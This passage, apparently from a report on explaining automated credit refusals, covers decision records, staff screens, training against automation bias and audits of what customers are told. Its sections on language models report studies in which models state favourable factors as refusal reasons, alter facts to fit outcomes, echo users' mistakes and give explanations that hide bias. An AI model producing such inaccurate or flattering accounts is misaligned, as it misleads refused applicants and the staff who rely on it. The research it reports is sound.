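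Conflicting explanations can also create legal trouble. Bauer and colleagues discuss this risk in their proposal for an independent body that would explain credit scores to consumers. If the body's report differed from the lender's own explanation, the lender's could look misleading, and the customer might use the difference to claim damages. A customer has similar evidence when a lender's letter and its call centre give different explanations.

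### One decision record

The remedy is to work out the reasons once, when the system makes the decision, and store them in a decision record. The letter, the screen and the underwriter's file then take their reasons from the record instead of calculating their own. The driver's record might look like this after a successful review:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Eight months in current job (application form, 1 March); $4,000 owed on a $5,000 card limit (credit bureau, 1 March); other entries with source and date |
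| Output | 120 points, cut-off 130, refused by the scoring system on 3 March |
| Reasons | 1. Length of employment. 2. Card use |
| How the reasons were chosen | Largest shortfalls compared with the average for people just above the cut-off |
| System version | Scorecard 4.2 |
| Referral | 10 March, call centre: "Drove for another firm for six years before this job, no gap. Payslips attached. Form asks only about current employer." |
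| Override | 15 March, underwriter: approved because payslips show more than six years of continuous work as a driver |
| What the customer was told | 4 March, letter with both reasons; 10 March, same reasons by phone, and that the system doesn't use working hours; 15 March, approval after review by an underwriter |

A lender could easily forget to store how it chose the reasons, and then nobody could later tell why employment came before card use. For a scorecard, it is enough to store the comparison group's average points. SHAP needs a comparison dataset, which often includes personal data about past customers. Bauer and colleagues warn that reusing such data for explanations may conflict with EU limits on the purposes for which firms can use it. If the lender stores the finished reasons, it at least doesn't have to go back to that data whenever someone asks a question.

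The system version matters because lenders change their scorecards. If the driver asks in May about his March refusal, running his application through a new scorecard would not explain the decision made in March. The file should also keep the old value of any corrected entry, because a wrong balance that led to a refusal is still part of the explanation after the bureau corrects it.

Some inputs need an explanation of what they are based on. In the credit model built by Pratama and Tseng, an internal loan grade was the second most important factor, while an earlier default ranked sixteenth of 17. But the grade depended partly on earlier defaults, so an explanation based on the model's weights could mention the grade and omit the default that had lowered it. The researchers warn that such an explanation could be misleading about the decision even if it described the model accurately.

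An underwriter's decision needs its own reasons, whether it changes or confirms the automated result. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook on the British guidance of the same name, advises organisations to explain how and why a person reached a judgement with the help of AI, and to keep proof that they gave people explanations. A copy of the letter records only the written explanation, so the employee should add a line or two about any conversation.

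### The same reasons in different detail

The driver's letter could give the two reasons as eight months in his job and 80% of his card limit in use. The employee's screen would add the points, the source of each figure, what would have changed the result and how to refer the case. The underwriter would see all four factors, any fixed rules and the supporting documents. The reasons and their order would be the same in each view. The underwriter's file could still show how far the driver was from the highest possible points, but under a heading such as "further analysis", so that nobody quotes it to him as the reason for the refusal.

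People who do different jobs need different amounts of detail. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, experienced doctors wanted brief signals to compare with their own judgement, while less experienced ones needed fuller reasoning to learn from. A radiologist complained that the system showed everyone the same thing and sketched one display for experts and another for trainees. A new loan adviser and an underwriter with 20 years' experience probably differ in much the same way.

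Some companies already give different audiences different explanations. According to Bauer and colleagues, Schufa gives consumers simplified explanations of their scores in an app and discloses the full details only to data protection authorities. This is risky because whoever simplifies an explanation also chooses what to leave out. When a bank refuses an applicant, it could stress changes that make the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility, such as earning more, and play down an illegal pattern in the model.

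The US commentary quoted by Shanklin and colleagues bars the lender from excluding any principal reason. The lender can therefore leave the points out of the driver's letter, but it can't leave out his short employment just because someone finds it awkward.

*Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026) recommends that both the customer and the human adviser be able to understand why an AI tool suggests a loan or finds none suitable. Its guidelines for German banks also call for plain explanations that include the key factors and what would change the outcome. The guidelines are based on legal analysis and ten expert interviews, so they are informed advice rather than evidence of what customers understand.

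### What to put on the employee's screen

Firms can show staff the system's reasons before or after they form their own view. Seeing the reasons first saves time but may lead people to look only for facts that fit. In the field experiment by Lu, Wang and Zhang, every evaluator judged the loan before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, so the good results can't show that the order helped. Asking underwriters for a first view makes sense because they can change the result. An adviser who only has to explain a refusal needs the reasons straight away.

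The screen should also give staff sentences they can repeat to a customer. Lee and colleagues recommend explanations that staff can pass on. Instead of "Length of employment", the screen could show "You've been in your current job for eight months, and our scorecard gives more points for longer employment." Whoever runs the scorecard has to write that sentence, because an adviser may not know whether longer employment always earns more points.

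Telling customers what would have changed the result is only useful if the explanation accounts for every rule. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation mentioned only that the assets were over the limit. If the family brought them below the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

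Arunkumar V tested simplified versions of seven sets of rules, three for public benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of them, when an application failed for two or more reasons, fixing only one was almost never enough. The tests used possible combinations of facts, not real applicants. In the benefit rules, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by anything the applicant could reasonably change. In those cases, the screen should show the employee that no reasonable change would help.

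The test function that the US loan officer wanted could find workable changes to an application by running an altered copy through the stored version of the system. Keeping the copy separate from the live application would stop staff from submitting the altered entries.

Warnings about missing data would help with cases like the man's severance payment. An adviser who saw "No income recorded; this form cannot record severance pay" would know what to ask about. The radiologist interviewed by Lee and colleagues wanted a similar warning when scan quality or unfamiliar data might make the AI less reliable. The FCA experiment offers some support for showing what the system left out, but its participants were members of the public. Staff would soon stop reading a warning that appeared on every application, so the system should show one only when the missing fact could change the result.

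Staff can record an unusual fact in a free-text field, but a scoring system that uses only fixed fields won't take it into account, and the customer may wrongly assume that the bank has considered it. An entry in the field should therefore send the case to a person. Staff should also have to state what the fact is and which document proves it, which makes comments such as "nice couple" and unnecessary medical details less likely.

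Staff should have to answer the same two questions when they use a referral button. A button makes it quicker to ask for a review, but if it takes only one click, staff may refer cases without reading them. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, referring every case led to twice as many mistakes as the system made alone.

A screen that staff can turn towards the customer makes it harder to invent reasons and easier to spot a mistyped income. It needs its own layout, without internal notes, fraud warnings or charts in which red means something good. It should also show how to ask for a review, so that customers with new information don't treat what they see as final.

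### How much to hold back

Complete detail can hinder customers, as the exact decision rule did in the FCA experiment, so giving the main reasons first and more on request is better than printing the whole record.

Fraud controls are a harder case. Arunkumar V points out that giving every reason for refusing access to a computer system could help an attacker probe its rules. For benefits, there is a case for giving every reason, because an applicant who learns only one of three may fix it, reapply and be refused again, losing time and money. Lenders face both problems. If a lender refused someone because it could not verify their address, it can tell them so without describing how it checks addresses. It should not give a less sensitive reason, such as income, instead. The employee's screen should show which team can answer further questions, because an employee who sees a blank space may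 guess.

Customers may also try to game the system. Bauer and colleagues note that people with more financial knowledge may improve the visible factors without reducing the underlying risk. The driver, for example, could borrow from his brother to pay down his card the day before he applies and repay him from the card the day after. Paying the debt off for good would not be gaming the system. A lender worried about temporary repayments could score the average balance over six months, which is harder to manipulate, and still tell customers that card use matters.

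Fixed scripts keep staff to the recorded reasons but can stop them from answering customers' questions. If the driver asks whether his irregular hours counted against him and the employee can only repeat "length of employment and card use", he may keep believing they did. The lender should set the facts and let staff choose the wording. Staff could then rephrase the reasons and say whether the system uses a particular factor, but not add reasons of their own.

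### Language models that draft explanations

A language model could turn the decision record into a letter for the customer, a script for the adviser and a note for the underwriter. The quality of all three depends heavily on whether the model is given the reasons for the decision or has to guess them.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three commercial models on 500 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. Given a ranked list of factors, the models reproduced it perfectly in all but one of 3,000 outputs, which changed missed payments in the "past 2 years" to the "past 2 months". When the models had to choose the four most important of 24 factors themselves, they found fewer than one of the correct four on average, compared with about 0.7 for choosing at random. Two worked examples raised the average to between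 0.7 and 2.1, depending on the language model and the credit model. A language model that sees only the application and the result is therefore much like a consultant who falls back on common causes of refusal.

Copying a list of factors is easier than writing an explanation of them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gave five models each person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP weights, then had them explain the decision in prose. The study used 400 real records on credit, employment and education, but most of the refusals were hypothetical.

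| Model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of its errors about whether a factor counted for or against someone, the model presented a favourable factor as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the credit data, for example, having no checking account surprisingly counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. It also changed some facts to fit the outcome, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had received few.

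These errors affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini named the most important factor correctly for 90% of the men in the credit data but only 65% of the women. It tended to name the checking account as most important, which was right less often for women. Hiding the applicant's sex from the model wouldn't solve this, because the error came from other facts.

Telling a model about a protected characteristic caused a different problem. In 38% of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that race and gender had played no part. The explanations had a 250-word limit, so these statements left less room for the applicant's other details. In the study, a more accurate model removed the first kind of difference and withholding protected characteristics removed most of the second, so a lender would need to do both.

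Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the draft. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: every factor in the text must come from the supplied list, its direction must match the weights, and the most important factor must appear. Their faulty summary would have failed all three. It reversed three factors and left out the size of the loan, which raised the risk nearly three times as much as any other factor. If a draft fails, the system can send a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a version in which a second language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the draft, compares them with the original table and sends corrections to the first model. A template with two reasons and two figures may be enough for a letter as simple as the driver's.

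### Language models that answer customers

Customers may prefer to ask a chatbot why the lender refused them and what to do next. A true answer can still leave them with the wrong plan, as happened to the family applying for public housing in the example.

Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and calculated whether changing the facts each one cited could reverse the refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, changing those facts could reverse it for 92% to 99% of the explanations from the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For the smallest open models, whose weights anyone can download, the range was 23% to 70%. When there were four or more separate reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

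Asking the models for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. In a test with three small models, supplying all the reasons from the decision software raised their average score to 95%. Most small models also did better when they wrote to the applicant with no length limit than when they wrote a note of two to four sentences for an internal log, mostly because they had more space. A lender that pastes its short internal notes into a chat may therefore leave out reasons the customer needs.

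The test behind these percentages was lenient, because an explanation passed if any change to the facts it cited could lead to approval, even a change it didn't suggest. When Arunkumar V told the three small models to state exactly what the person should change, following their advice would have led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases. The decision system should therefore calculate the change, and the language model should put it into words.

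Using another language model to check the answers works only if that model is asked the right question. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three models gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, including many that an applicant could have followed and still been refused. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of the three models separated useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly. The study used invented applications and fixed rules, so it doesn't show how well chatbots explain credit models learned from data or how real customers respond.

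A chatbot should read the same decision record as staff and save its answers there, so employees can see what it has told the customer. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ also want banks to tell customers they are talking to an AI system and to offer human help by phone, in a branch or by chat when the reasoning is unclear.

A lender that lets a language model make the decision cannot simply record the reasons the model gives. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found that models' explanations sometimes hid the influence of social bias and sometimes misstated which medical evidence had affected their answers. Matton discovered this by changing facts in the questions and measuring how the answers changed. A lender would have to test its model in a similar way before telling a customer that a particular fact had led to the refusal.

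## Training staff and checking what customers were told

A complete decision record doesn't guarantee that customers get a true explanation. The German loan consultants had a page of reasons in front of them and still gave customers reasons that weren't on it. A lender therefore has to train staff for the conversation with the customer and then check what they said.

### What staff need to be able to do

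Training is more useful when it is built around questions that customers ask and mistakes that systems make. After a general course on AI, an adviser may still be unable to tell the delivery driver whether his irregular hours counted against him.

| Staff should be able to | Test case | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the system uses and ignores | The driver asks about his irregular hours | "No, the system doesn't use your hours" |
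| Recognise a doubtful output | A red light, an entered income of €1,900 and a payslip for €2,900 | Finds the mismatch and corrects the entry |
| Explain a refusal faithfully | The record lists length of employment and card use | Names both and adds nothing |
| Admit not knowing | The customer asks what "unstable financial situation" means | Says so, and promises an answer by a set date |
| Refer | A severance payment that the form can't record | Sends the underwriter the amounts, dates and documents |

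Staff need a one-page list of the facts the system uses, its fixed rules and the common circumstances it has no field for. Whoever runs the system should write the list and revise it with each new version of the system.

Staff also need to know how often the system is wrong, and in which direction. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for mines with the help of an automated detector. When the detector raised more false alarms, participants who didn't know its false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common. Participants who knew the rate hardly changed their willingness to report one. A bank could tell its advisers, for example, that underwriters who rechecked a random sample of refusals disagreed with 5% of them, mostly for people whose income had recently changed.

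### Practising on wrong outputs

Closed cases make good exercises because the bank already knows what was wrong with them. A trainer might prepare 20 files, four of them with a wrong output: a mistyped income, a missing severance payment, a reason code from somebody else's application and a written summary that reverses a factor. The other 16 outputs would be right, though one or two should give a reason that looks strange. Staff then decide whether to accept, correct or refer each case, in about the time they would have at work. The trainer should count the correct outputs they challenged as well as the errors they caught. Someone who challenges all 20 will catch every error, but would overwhelm the underwriters by doing the same at work.

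Experienced staff also need practice at spotting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Trainers could also start with a run of correct suggestions, since errors at work usually come after a long series of correct results.

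*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends similar simulations for doctors. It also recommends that they make a first assessment without the AI, use structured checks for contradictions, and pause when the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition. Underwriters could do all of this. An adviser with less time could ask which fact in the file fits a result worst before accepting it.

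Some training should bring frontline staff and underwriters together. HIIG found that no person or institution involved in German lending had a complete overview of the automated process. It recommends regular technical and procedural training, and better internal communication so that everyone from counter staff to risk analysts understands the system's logic and limits.

In a joint session, an adviser could bring a refusal she could not explain. The analyst would show what else was in the file, someone who runs the system would say what the reason code meant, and everyone would write down what they would have told the customer. If six people write six different reasons, the code is probably too vague and the bank should reword it. The person who runs the system needs to attend, because otherwise every adviser could end up repeating an analyst's guess about what a code means.

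### What trials of training have found

The most useful trial for this purpose is an old one on simulated flying, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. It tested 144 students who worked alone or in pairs with an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and participants could have detected each one from instruments they knew were always accurate. One group learned that they could check the aid, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to rely on such aids too much, what errors this causes and how to avoid them.

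The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Dividing the gap between the third group and the first by the typical spread of scores gives the effect size:

d = (3.84 − 2.59) / 1.67 ≈ 0.75

That is a fairly large effect for a short briefing, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training also made no difference to how often they missed events that the aid failed to announce. Telling people that they must check did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding a second person or displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. A bank should therefore not expect much from adding "Please check this result" to every screen.

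Seeing an automated aid fail seems to help with the errors that Skitka's training didn't reduce. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might. Those who had seen the aid miss faults went on to miss fewer themselves, but were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. People may learn to distrust only the part of a system they have seen fail. If so, an adviser who has practised on mistyped incomes won't necessarily notice a wrong reason code, so the exercises should include both.

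An experiment closer to office work had a less encouraging result. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten job applicants in each of two tasks, using a dashboard with three planted errors per task. Participants who read a warning that such systems make mistakes opened about 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, compared with eight in the control group (d = 0.67), and checked more of the applicants' original answers in the second (d = 0.55 to 0.64). They did not choose better applicants in either task, but they rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72.

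The control group already picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so the warning may have had little room to improve the choices. People who checked more tended to choose better, whichever instructions they had read. Still, the higher self-ratings are a reason not to judge a course by whether staff say they feel more careful.

Teaching people about AI in general has also had disappointing results. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course did not significantly change how accurately people ranked survival items with an AI assistant's help. The assistant tended to repeat users' mistakes, and the more of them it repeated, the worse its advice was. An adviser who asks a chatbot "Was it his irregular hours?" could likewise get her own guess back, so training should teach staff to ask what is in the decision record instead.

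A review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. A lender can reasonably expect training to reduce how many errors staff accept, but should keep other safeguards for the errors that remain.

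How long the benefit lasts is unknown. Skitka and Kupfer tested people in the same session as the instructions and did not test them again later. The nearest evidence concerns help from AI rather than training. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged true and false information better while a chatbot was helping them, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. Staff who do well with a trainer beside them may do no better alone a month later. A bank can easily check this by giving staff ten new files three months after training.

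Staff may also fail to apply their training when doing so is inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If staff have to fill in a four-page form to refer a case, shortening the form may help more than another training course.

These experiments tested whether people noticed errors, not what they told customers afterwards. A lender that wants to know whether training makes explanations more truthful will have to measure that itself.

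### Moderate knowledge and accountability

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary by a researcher at the US think tank, cites a study of decision support in health care for two findings. People with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while novices and experts were better at judging how much to trust it. Making people accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy reduced automation bias. The two findings appear to come from separate experiments, neither of them about health care.

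In the experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a plane was friendly or hostile, then showed them advice and let them change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% for those with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

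These percentages count every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't show how much of the reliance was excessive. "Moderate" also overstates the AI background of the people who switched most, which was about average for a sample in which only 25 of 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The result is a reason to be wary of superficial familiarity with AI, but it compares different people, so it can't show that a short course would make a novice switch as often as the people at the peak.

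Knowing the job may matter as much as knowing about AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, which used the same task, military cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and comparable members of the public in 9%. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice planes correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less need of advice. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch their answers when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. For loan staff, the equivalent would be learning to read a payslip quickly and knowing the system's record on similar cases.

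The accountability finding comes from flight simulations. Kupfer and colleagues describe one in which holding participants responsible for their overall performance or for making accurate decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues placed airline-type accountability demands on professional pilots in a simulator, the pilots' performance did not change significantly.

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. In Kupfer's experiment, one group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the system's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.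 They said they felt more responsible but checked no more than the control group. Just adding "You are responsible for this decision" to a staff manual therefore probably changes very little.

### The AI Act's literacy duty

European employers also have a legal duty related to staff training, though it has been weakened. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and users of AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this in July with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. According to the preamble, the change was made because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies.

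Employers must take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it affects. The duty extends beyond high-risk systems and covers contractors who operate a system for the organisation, such as an outside call centre. The amended article expressly does not require employers to guarantee any particular level of AI literacy. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, still refers to "a sufficient level", but those words are no longer in the article.

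Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) explains in *AI literacy* that the law requires no certificate, standard course or AI officer. The agency recommends recording what the training covered, how long it lasted and who attended, then evaluating whether it met its aims. It also warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed as a result.

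A one-hour online course on the history of AI might therefore partly satisfy Article 4 without helping customers. From December 2027, the stricter rules on high-risk systems will require more, so a bank that trains its advisers on its own system's outputs now will have less to do then.

### Comparing conversations with the record

The most direct check is to listen to what staff said and compare it with the decision record. Suppose a lender draws 200 refusals at random from those with a recorded conversation. A reviewer counts a match if the employee named the main recorded reasons, correctly said whether each counted for or against the applicant, and added no others. A second reviewer should independently score some of the same conversations. If the two reviewers often disagree, the definition of a match is too loose.

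The stated reason matches the record in 164 of the 200 conversations, or 82%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so the lender should also calculate a 95% interval, a range that would include the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples:

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.82 ± 0.053

The true share is therefore probably between 77% and 87%. If the lender has 10,000 such conversations a year, between 1,300 and 2,300 customers heard something that did not match the record.

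The 36 mismatches matter more than the percentage. Suppose that in 14 of them the employee made up a reason or added one. In 12, the employee correctly read out what was on the screen, but the screen used a different comparison group from the record. In the remaining ten, the employee said only that the score was too low. Training might prevent most of the first 14. Correcting the screen would fix the next 12 and raise the match rate to 88% without any training. In the last ten, the employee may have had nothing better to say, because the system gave no usable reason.

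The lender should be careful when comparing branches or judging whether the match rate has improved. If 20 of the conversations came from one branch and 13 of them matched, the branch's rate would be 65%, but its confidence interval would run from 44% to 86%, which includes the company average. A match rate of 88% in a second sample of 200 would be encouraging, but the true change could be anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 13. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 82% to 88%, the lender would need about 550 conversations in each sample.

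A match between the explanation and the record means only that the employee passed on the recorded reasons. The reviewer should note separately whether the customer learned that a system made the decision, what data it used and how to ask for a review. The record can also be wrong, so somebody should check a few of the recorded reasons against the system.

### Test customers and planted errors

Recordings usually cover phone calls but not meetings in a branch, where the German consultants kept their screens turned away from customers. A lender can check what staff say in branches by sending test customers to ask about refusals prepared in advance. It should set up these refusals on dummy accounts so that the tests don't leave false applications in anyone's credit history.

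Every test customer should ask the same few questions, including at least one that tempts staff to guess. If the record doesn't mention working hours, the customer can ask, "Was it because I do shifts?" If the only reason is "unstable financial situation", the customer can ask what that means. Sending people of different ages, sexes and accents with the same file would show whether staff tell some of them more about their right to a review. Recorded calls can't show this as clearly, because real customers' cases also differ.

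Test customers show how staff explain a result but not whether staff would notice a wrong one. To test that, the lender can plant errors among the cases staff review, ideally in a copy of the system that can't send decisions to anyone. Staff should know such tests happen, though not when. Judging individuals on a handful of errors would be unfair, since someone who catches five of eight might well have caught seven of a different eight. Results for a whole team, sorted by type of error, are much more informative.

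The lender should also plant only a few errors at a time. When 12 of 40 outputs are wrong, as in the radiology experiment, people may soon become suspicious and appear more careful than they are on an ordinary day, when perhaps one output in 100 is wrong.

### What a 98% acceptance rate means

Many managers already know how often staff accept the system's output, because this is easy to measure. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a team is careful or careless. Suppose three teams each review 1,000 outputs and accept 980 of them.

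| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Team B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Team C | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

Teams A, B and C each accepted 98% of results and overrode 2%. Team A made no mistakes. Team B missed every error and rejected 20 good results. Team C rejected no good results but accepted four out of five bad ones.

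To tell them apart, the lender has to know which outputs were wrong. It knows this for invented cases because it planted the errors. For real cases, it can have underwriters decide a random sample again without seeing the output or the first decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* sorts its results as the table does, separating people who followed wrong advice from those who rejected right advice.

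Overall accuracy can mislead managers too, because it can improve even when staff miss more of the events that an automated aid fails to flag. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 80 students, those with an automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without one. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.4 on average, compared with 0.2 for those without it.

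### Complaints and appeals

Complaints and appeals help the lender find mistakes that nobody thought to look for, but their totals are hard to interpret. For example, if 50 of 1,000 refused customers ask for a review and underwriters reverse 20 of the refusals, the reversal rate is 40%. The next year, staff tell every refused customer how to ask, 150 do, and underwriters reverse 45 refusals, or 30%. Appeals have tripled and a smaller share succeed, but 25 more customers get the right decision.

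A fall in complaints is just as ambiguous, since staff may only have become better at persuading people to accept a refusal. Individual cases are more informative than totals. For each reversal, the lender can record whether the cause was a wrong entry, new evidence, a system fault or a different judgement by the underwriter, and then review the first conversation with the customer. If the customer mentioned the decisive fact and the adviser didn't act on it, training should address that. If the adviser tried to refer the case but the rules didn't allow it, management should change the rules.

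### How measures go wrong

When managers reward staff for hitting a number, staff will find the easiest way to hit it. Suppose a bank worries about automation bias and tells its analysts to override 5% of outputs. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, even an analyst who finds all 20 has to overturn another 30 that were right. If the bank instead caps overrides at 1% of outputs, at least ten of the 20 errors will stand. The bank would do better to check whether each decision was justified in a sample of overrides and a sample of acceptances.

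Checks on conversations can fail in a similar way. An employee who knows that the reviewer listens for the recorded reasons may recite them at the start of every call, then add, "Between you and me, it's probably your shifts." A reviewer who stops listening after the first minute, or software that searches the transcript for the right phrases, would count the call as a match, even though the customer will probably remember the remark about shifts. Reviewers should therefore listen to the whole call, especially to what the employee says after the customer's first objection.

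Targets for short calls also discourage truthful explanations, because a made-up reason is often the quickest way to end the conversation. Scoring sheets that mark "I don't know" as a failure have the same effect. An employee who admits not knowing, finds out the answer and calls back on the promised day should score higher than one who guesses, but reviewers can only see the difference by checking whether the second call took place.
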